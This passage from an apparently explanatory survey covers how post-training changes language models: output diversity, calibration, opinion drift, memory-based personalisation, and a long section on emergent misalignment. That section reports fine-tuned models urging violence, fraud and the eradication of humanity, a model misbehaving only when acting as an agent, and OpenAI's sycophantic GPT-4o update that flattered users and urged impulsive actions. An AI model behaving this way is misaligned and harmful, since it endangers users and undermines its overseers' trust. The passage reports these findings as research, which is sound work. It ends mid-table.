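Embeddings also miss much of what readers notice. In a study of 90 pairs of answers by Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning, and no significant correlation with their ratings of similarity in form. The researchers then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using the score

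(random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within a model)

The random distance comes from answers drawn from all models and prompts. A score of 1 means two models' answers differ no more than two answers from the same model, and 0 means they differ as much as random answers. The score was 0.91 for embeddings, 0.34 for overlap in wording and 0.12 for the way answers open, which suggests that different models say similar things in different words.

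Between 2024 and 2026, a single model's answers to the same prompt became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Differences between models grew on 14 of 21. Newer models seem to be developing distinct styles more than converging on a shared one. These studies mostly compare finished assistants, so they can't show how much of the similarity was already present in the base models.

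### Asking for several answers

A user who asks for one joke about coffee five times may get the same joke each time, because the single most likely joke is always the same. The method in *Verbalized Sampling* is to ask for five jokes at once, each with its probability, so that even the most likely response has to contain different jokes. The method increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Much of the variety evidently survived post-training but became harder to elicit.

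The stated probabilities may not be what makes the method work. On a scale from 1 to 4, people rated diversity at 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time, 2.93 for five requested together, and 3.01 for five requested with probabilities. The probabilities helped more with poems, where the corresponding ratings were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as just asking for many answers, and sometimes worse.

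Rewording a prompt can also make answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over ideas they already used. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), prompts for diversity reduced the similarity of teaching materials by 28.0% for leading commercial models but only 11.7% for open-weight ones. Fine-tuning the open-weight models reduced similarity by 20.6%, but only 75% of the fine-tuned models' comments were accurate or relevant enough.

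Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should imitate, and that supervised fine-tuning can bring a model's diversity closer to that of the data whether it starts too high or too low. Comparing whole answers with each other can also overstate how much diversity a reader loses. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuned models gave answers that were more alike but included more perspectives in each one.

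### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Simulated surveys require models to vary their answers in the right proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. But when asked to describe the 70/30 distribution in a single answer, it got the proportions right.

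The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the actual and intended probabilities. If A should be chosen with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, always answering A gives an error of (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. Averaged over five tasks, the error was higher in the tuned model than in the base model, at 0.34 against 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.54 against 0.20 for Qwen2.5 7B. In OLMo 2, it rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Further pretraining of Qwen on code did not increase the error, so the cause seems to be training as an assistant rather than extra training in general.

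Jang and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 100 questions from American opinion surveys and descriptions of imaginary respondents. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of respondent-question pairs. Pooling the answers of 100 imaginary respondents gave an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results, while asking the model once for the distribution of answers gave an error of 0.22.

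### Predicting what people do in experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict individual choices. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed and another if it didn't. The model reads the transcript up to each response, and its score is

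−ln(probability the model gave to the participant's actual response)

averaged over all responses. A lower score is better. A probability of 80% gives 0.22, and one of 10% gives 2.30. The best model overall, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%.

Post-trained versions of Qwen, Llama and Olmo predicted people less well than their base versions in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, so these gaps are very small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the tuned model was worse than one from the base model about 53% of the time,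 compared with 50% if there were no difference.

In Qwen, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, perhaps because reasoning training rewards correct answers and people often use shortcuts that lead to wrong ones.

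Narrower predictions could produce such a gap on their own. If 60% of people choose A, a model that gives A 60% has an average log loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% has a loss of 1.23, although A is the top choice of both. Binz and colleagues therefore checked how often each model's top choice matched the participant's response. Post-trained models did worse on this measure too, so greater certainty can't be the only cause. The chat template doesn't explain the gap either, because the main results were obtained without it and including it made the tuned models' predictions worse.

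Adding details about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and psychiatric diagnoses, barely helped. These details came before the transcript, in the form of an interview. Their effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. One possible reason is that the transcript already includes the participant's earlier choices, which may reveal more than general facts about them. Such details might still help to reproduce a group's average answers, which this test did not measure.

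Post-training can also make a model more human-like when it aims to. Researchers fine-tuned Centaur on an earlier, smaller collection of experiments, and it predicted people's behaviour better on new tasks, with an average effect of 0.28. This gain is larger than the average loss from ordinary post-training, so the loss seems to come from what developers currently train models to do rather than from fine-tuning itself.

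### Calibration before and after post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. Sharpening the probabilities can worsen calibration without changing any answers. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 70% and the alternative 30%, and is right 70% of the time. Raising both probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them gives 93% and 7%, but the model is still right only 70% of the time.

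*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) recounts that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 found that post-training made calibration worse. The GPT-4 report made this problem widely known. Most benchmarks also score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

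Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured calibration in newer models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question. They sorted the confidence values into ten bands and calculated the expected calibration error, the sum over all bands of

(share of values in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

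They did this for the probabilities that the models gave to each option, and again for the percentages that the models stated when asked how likely each option was to be correct:

| Model | Option probabilities, base | Option probabilities, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
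| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The average error in option probabilities rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.22 in the tuned models, even though accuracy improved. Removing the chat template from the tuned models lowered the error only to 0.19, so most of the increase came from the changed weights. Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even in the base models. A model that gave 100% confidence to all four options would have an error of 0.75, and some tuned models came close to that.

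The tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as a user's. When they stated their confidence as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 percentage points. Presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence reduced the calibration error by a similar amount.

Developers can correct a model's stated confidence without retraining it, by checking how often the model is right at each confidence level and adjusting the stated confidence to match. In *BAS* (2026), this typically cut the calibration error on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from between 60% and 90% to a few per cent. But a model that is right 10% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 10% confidence in every answer, and this wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

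Another option is to reward calibration during training. *CALIBER* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for correct answers and for accurate confidence estimates made before and after it reasons. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this method had one of the lowest calibration errors of the methods compared.

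## Values and character after fine-tuning

Post-training also affects the advice a model gives, the side it takes on disputed questions and how it treats its users. Developers train for much of this on purpose, but these behaviours can also change as a side effect of training on something else.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

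A control experiment kept the insecure code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that training on this version largely avoided the harmful answers. The code was nearly identical, so code alone can't explain the effect. The original training answers implied that the assistant was harming an unsuspecting user, while those in the control implied that it was doing what the user asked.

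Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight questions, but in 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight afterwards because they produced interesting answers. The 6% figure is therefore the better estimate, and even at 20% the model usually answered normally.

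Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and got a stronger effect from bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect can't simply come from losing that training.

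Reinforcement learning can also cause broad misalignment, as it did when Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Because rewards carry so little information, the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something the model already represented.

### Differences between models

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They then had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this opening with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

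Another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the drop in the average score from the secure to the insecure version, for two runs with different random seeds:

| Model | Total weights | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
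| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no clear effect. Larger models were more susceptible (a correlation of 0.67), but the training data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B gave no misaligned answers after training on insecure code, but gave them about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice.

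A misalignment rate of a few per cent doesn't show that a model has picked up malicious intent from its training data. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for stronger evidence in this field, describes training on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences, after which 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. Nadaf found that even the original control failed in Qwen2.5-14B, with 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the security-course version.

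An overall rate of harmful behaviour also hides which kinds of harm a model does. Using eight models and 13 training datasets, Domingues and colleagues tested for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data and compared most models with versions trained on good answers to the same prompts. They found that models with almost the same overall rate could differ greatly in which behaviours had increased.

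### Fine-tuning as the choice of a character

A model has to represent the people in a novel or a forum argument to predict the next line. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as one such character, which post-training selects and refines. On this account, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give the answer it contains.

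In terms of Bayes' rule, an example multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful by

(chance that a malicious assistant gives this answer) / (chance that a helpful one does)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at one to a million. If a malicious assistant would secretly add a security hole to its code 50% of the time and a helpful one would add one by accident 5% of the time, each insecure answer multiplies the odds by 10, and six of them make the odds even. If the user has asked for insecure code, both would provide it, so the odds don't change. Real training is less tidy, but the calculation explains why the reason for a request can matter more than the code.

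Developers can reduce misalignment from fine-tuning by adding an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which this method, called inoculation prompting, cut misalignment in GPT-4.1 mini from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could still bring much of the behaviour back.

Evidence from inside the models supports the account. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's internal states for part of its pretraining data, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. They narrowed 2.1 million features to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is active in ordinary text mainly on quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's internal states produced misaligned answers, and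 subtracting it from those of the misaligned versions suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with one of them made an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers traced such features to a million documents from an open pretraining dataset, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a pretrained model's internal states on the test questions helped predict how aligned its answers to them would be after narrow fine-tuning.

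Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text with two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and used the differences in the model's internal states to find a few directions that represent the speaker's character. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the character directions to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes that behaviour spread. The directions also came from a model that had already been through post-training, and might have formed during that stage.

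These models may be less unified than the word "character" suggests. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control or violated privacy, while models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice, and neither pattern matched the effect of any single feature. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be. In other explanations, the training process itself causes the spread. Domingues and colleagues note that differences in models and data have so far prevented a fair test of the competing explanations.

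### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and trained it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice, a different subject, reduced it to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original levels after 180 training steps, and the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

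*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that further training on most kinds of good data lowered misalignment in three open models, regardless of which bad data had caused it.

Part of the speed may come from features of the good examples other than their content, such as their length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to restore a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. This result comes from one small model, but the other studies would be more convincing with the same check.

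Tests can also miss misalignment that remains after fine-tuning. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model became misaligned under realistic training conditions. Standard alignment training made it behave well on chat-like prompts, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

Developers may be able to avoid this misalignment by stopping fine-tuning earlier. In the open models that became misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint before the change had already learned an average of 93% of the coding task. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the character account, in which becoming malicious is the easiest way to learn the task. However, the internal change may begin well before the misaligned behaviour. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature grow when only 5% of the training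 data was bad, too little for any misaligned answers to appear in their tests.

Good conduct can spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model did better than one trained on the standard mixture on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on code.

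### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions expressed by four Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models throughout post-training. At regular checkpoints, they asked the models 550 questions across 11 topics, including whether a country should stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT on WildChat and Alpaca, neither of which was created to teach opinions, changed models' opinions early in training, in a direction that depended on the data. WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant answers are neutral. Training on it raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset in which 67% of the relevant answers are supportive, raised the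 same base model's supportive share by 15 points and hardly changed its neutral share.

The researchers then applied three methods of preference tuning. PPO is a common algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. With the popular dataset UltraFeedback, these were the changes in the supportive share, in percentage points:

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
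| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That description fits most of the table but not the figures for climate change, some of which exceed the 15 points from SFT on Alpaca. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but express much the same opinion.

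To test this, researchers created 9,453 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO left it unchanged. When the preferred answers were opposed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. PPO's penalty for diverging from the reference model kept the opinions stable, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Preference tuning can therefore change opinions, but it does so more easily in a direction that SFT has already made likely.

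SFT also seems to matter most in much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the finished products in tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both versions shared the same pretraining. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind reported that removing the SFT examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait, so a developer can't always find the source of a behaviour by searching the training data for examples of it.

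### Pretraining text about AI

Stories, news and research papers often portray AI systems as deceptive or hungry for power, and an assistant that has learned it is an AI might behave the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, about 1% of the data consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which showed the systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

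The test questions offered a good and a bad course of action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The researchers had written documents about the scenarios in one group of questions but not about those in the other. These are the shares of bad choices before post-training:

| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
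|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column matters most because the model trained on positive documents could have done well on the matching questions by memorising the approved choices. It did just as well on the other questions. The negative documents had a small effect on the matching questions, which didn't carry over to the others.

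All four models then went through the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still made the bad choice on 34% of the matching questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour did better than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that having more examples of a behaviour in the training data may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

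The documents can be added late in training. When they were added only in the final 1% of training before post-training, 15.2% of the model's choices after post-training were bad, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The positive documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 points.

These results may be compatible with the finding that SFT sets a model's opinions. Bhatia and colleagues did not vary the pretraining data, and Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly covered misuse by people, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AI systems seeking power. Pretraining may have the most influence over situations that post-training doesn't cover. A developer who trained directly on such situations might remove much of the 25-point gap.

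The experiment used one small model size, one run per condition, two-option questions and no reinforcement learning on reasoning. The positive documents also didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

### Return towards pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that a post-trained model tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it further. They call this tendency elasticity.

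Their argument treats a model as a compression program, since well-predicted text takes fewer bits, and training on several datasets as compressing them together. With limited capacity, the program saves the most space overall by favouring the largest dataset, because an extra bit per token costs more when there are more tokens. If someone adds a little new data, the program therefore gives up more precision on small datasets than on large ones. In the idealised result,

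(size of pretraining data) × (its loss of precision) ≈ (size of alignment data) × (its loss of precision)

Ji and colleagues compare the effect of further training to a force pulling on two springs joined end to end, which stretches the weaker spring further. The models that Tice and colleagues built were trained on about 550 billion tokens in pretraining and about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). If the disturbance were exactly inversely proportional to the amount of data, further training would disturb what these models learned in SFT about 140 times as much as what they learned in pretraining.

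In experiments on several models, Ji and colleagues found that further training reduced performance quickly until the model approached its pretrained behaviour, then slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those pretrained on more data.

The theory assumes that a model fits all its datasets at once. Real training uses them one after another, so recent data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The mathematics also shows only that a model loses its alignment faster than its pretraining, which can happen without any pull towards the pretrained state. Work by Springer and colleagues suggests that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, and this sensitivity might produce the same experimental results.

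Further fine-tuning, even on harmless data, can weaken a model's safety training, as elasticity would predict. But further training on 120 examples of secure code repaired the misaligned GPT-4o, moving it back towards the behaviour of a helpful assistant. The direction of the change seems to depend on the new data as well as on the amount of old data.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

A change in post-training can alter a product's behaviour for every user at once. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT at 500 million a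 week.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that stored memories about users sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

A modest change in rewards can have a large effect. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer leads by 0.2 on the main reward alone, but averaging the two signals puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. With exponential tilting at β = 0.1, the first lead multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 7.4, and the second multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by about 2.7. Adding the ratings therefore shifts the odds towards flattery by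 a factor of about 20. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights or measured how much each change contributed.

The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough problems to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, which removed much of the harm. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

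### Whether such changes are superficial

These cases are all consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis as a claim about knowledge and abilities. GPT-4o could presumably describe a bank robbery before fine-tuning on bad car advice, and a model needs no new skill to flatter its users. The changes also required little information, since a reward could cause them and a short round of training or a new system prompt could undo much of them.

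These results do contradict the narrower idea that post-training teaches only format and style. Llama 3 3B took different positions on immigration depending on its SFT data, and a fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank in reply to an ordinary request for help. The base model could already produce such text in a suitable story, but fine-tuning changed the substance of the advice it gave to users.

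Post-training may do more than select from what pretraining supplies. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that some features of post-trained models are not reused from pretraining. They add that researchers may find reused features easier to interpret than new ones, in which case the current evidence would exaggerate how much of an assistant's character came from pretraining.

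## How personalisation features reach the model

Training caused the changes of character described in the previous section. Most personalisation features only change the prompt, because retraining a model for each of its millions of users would be expensive.

### From a remark to the next answer

OpenAI's *Context Engineering for Personalization* (2026), a guide for developers, includes example code for a travel assistant with memory. The code shows every step in how personalisation reaches the model, though it is not the code behind ChatGPT.

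In one example, a user writes "Remember that I am vegetarian," and the model saves a short note about vegetarian meals with the keyword "dietary", using a tool described in its instructions. The instructions limit notes to lasting, useful facts that the user has stated, and forbid saving passport numbers or payment details. OpenAI didn't train the model for this tool, so the quality of the notes depends on how well the developer words the instructions.

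The program stores the note with its date in a list for the current session. When the session ends, a second model merges this list into the user's long-term notes. It removes duplicates, keeps the newer of two conflicting notes and drops anything temporary. For example, it should drop a request for a window seat "this time" and keep the user's older preference for aisle seats. OpenAI calls merging the most error-prone stage, and a mistake there can affect every later conversation.

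At the start of the next session, the program puts the six most recent notes into the prompt. The user already had five notes, so the diet note fits. One more note would push the oldest, a preference for high floors, out of the prompt, even if the user was about to book a hotel.

Other systems search the notes by meaning. In the version that Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, describe, a router first decides whether the question needs memories at all. If it does, an embedding model turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, q and h, and the program gives each passage the score

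(q · h) / (length of q × length of h)

The three passages with the highest scores go in front of the question. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. A question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) score (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while a passage at (4, −3) scores 0. The score measures how similar two texts are, not whether one matters to the other. A request for a picnic plan may not closely resemble a note about hay fever, even though the note should change the plan.

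In the travel example, the assembled prompt for a new request would look like this, in shortened form:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You are a concise, reliable travel concierge. |
| Profile | Home city: San Francisco. Seat: aisle. Tone: concise and friendly. |
| Memories | Vegetarian. Avoids checking bags on short trips. Usually prefers aisle seats. Likes central neighbourhoods. Likes to compare options. Prefers high floors. |
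| Rules for memories | Use them only when relevant. The user's latest message overrides everything. |
| New message | Find me a flight to Tokyo in May. |

The network processes all of this as one text. With the diet note in the prompt, the model is much more likely to offer to request a vegetarian meal, even though the new message doesn't mention food. The rules for memories are also text. The model usually follows them, but no program enforces them, and OpenAI warns that they are not a security boundary.

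### Instructions, memories and connected accounts

Commercial assistants take personal text from several places:

| Feature | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Custom instructions | The user writes them |
| Style preset | The company writes it and the user picks it from a menu |
| Saved memories | The user asks the assistant to remember something, or the assistant saves it unprompted |
| Past chats | The system picks out relevant details from earlier conversations |
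| Files and connected accounts | The system reads documents or, for example, emails in Gmail |

Custom instructions and presets give the model direct guidance on how to respond, and they stay the same until the user changes them. The other three mainly supply information. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for such information only when it is likely to improve the answer, and what it takes from past chats can change over time.

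The separate sources make a fact harder to remove. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete past conversations that used its content. ChatGPT can list the sources behind an answer, but OpenAI says the list may be incomplete.

ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, saved notes only during a conversation and usually needed a clear cue to save them. The notes also went out of date. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a user who has returned from Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open, and ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore because its memory is stale. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has gone through past chats and updated what ChatGPT remembers, so that "going to Singapore in July" becomes "went to Singapore in July 2026".

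OpenAI released a stronger version of this process in 2026. In the company's own tests, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 system. The rate of following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%, so the newer system still failed to follow them more than a quarter of the time.

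Personal information can also reach the weights. If a setting on a personal account allows it, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models. But this changes a model that many people share, so it isn't personalisation.

### New facts without new abilities

In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a user asks what to buy to get automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out which parts are compatible. With memory, it names the user's camera and underwater housing and recommends a particular flash trigger. The model could already look up and compare products, but without memory it had no record of which camera the user had.

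Facts like this can greatly affect which questions a model can answer. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) asked four models 1,000 questions about simulated users, such as whether a user had seasonal allergies. Without the users' chat histories, each model answered fewer than 3% correctly. More attempts would not have solved this problem, because a model can't tell which of its guesses about a stranger are right.

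What a model can do with a fact still depends on its training. A note that the user is an accountant won't improve the model's knowledge of tax law, though including the relevant tax rule might lead to a correct answer if the model can already apply such rules. Text in the prompt can also bring out an ability the model rarely shows, as worked examples did in the maths experiments.

### How well models follow stored preferences

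Feng and colleagues tested each preference in two ways. For a pollen allergy, for example, they asked the model whether it remembered the allergy, then asked it in a separate session to suggest a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A judge model then assessed whether the answer took the allergy into account better than an answer without memory.

The best of the 16 systems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its prompt, acted on about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. It recalled 99.3% of the preferences users had stated directly, 80.4% of those it had to infer from a conversation on a related topic, and 49.0% of those users had mentioned in passing during another task, such as polishing an email.

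The form of the stored text also mattered. The older and smaller model GPT-4o mini acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled when its prompt contained the full history, and on 54.6% when it used Mem0, a memory system that extracts short facts from conversations.

Feng and colleagues then examined 722 cases in which the Mem0 system had recalled a preference but not acted on it. Supplying the original conversation fixed 30.7% of them, so the search had failed in those cases. Stating the preference outright fixed another 53.0%, which suggests that the model had not picked it out of the conversation. In the remaining 16.2%, the model ignored the preference even when the prompt stated it. Systems were worst at acting on health preferences, where a mistake can do the most harm.

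Longer histories make it harder to infer what a user wants. The original PersonaMem benchmark, as *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes it, had 20 simulated users and histories of up to about a million tokens. Its successor, *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), has 1,000 simulated users who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly. The multiple-choice questions offer four reasonable answers, only one of which suits the user:

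| Model | What it reads about the user | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
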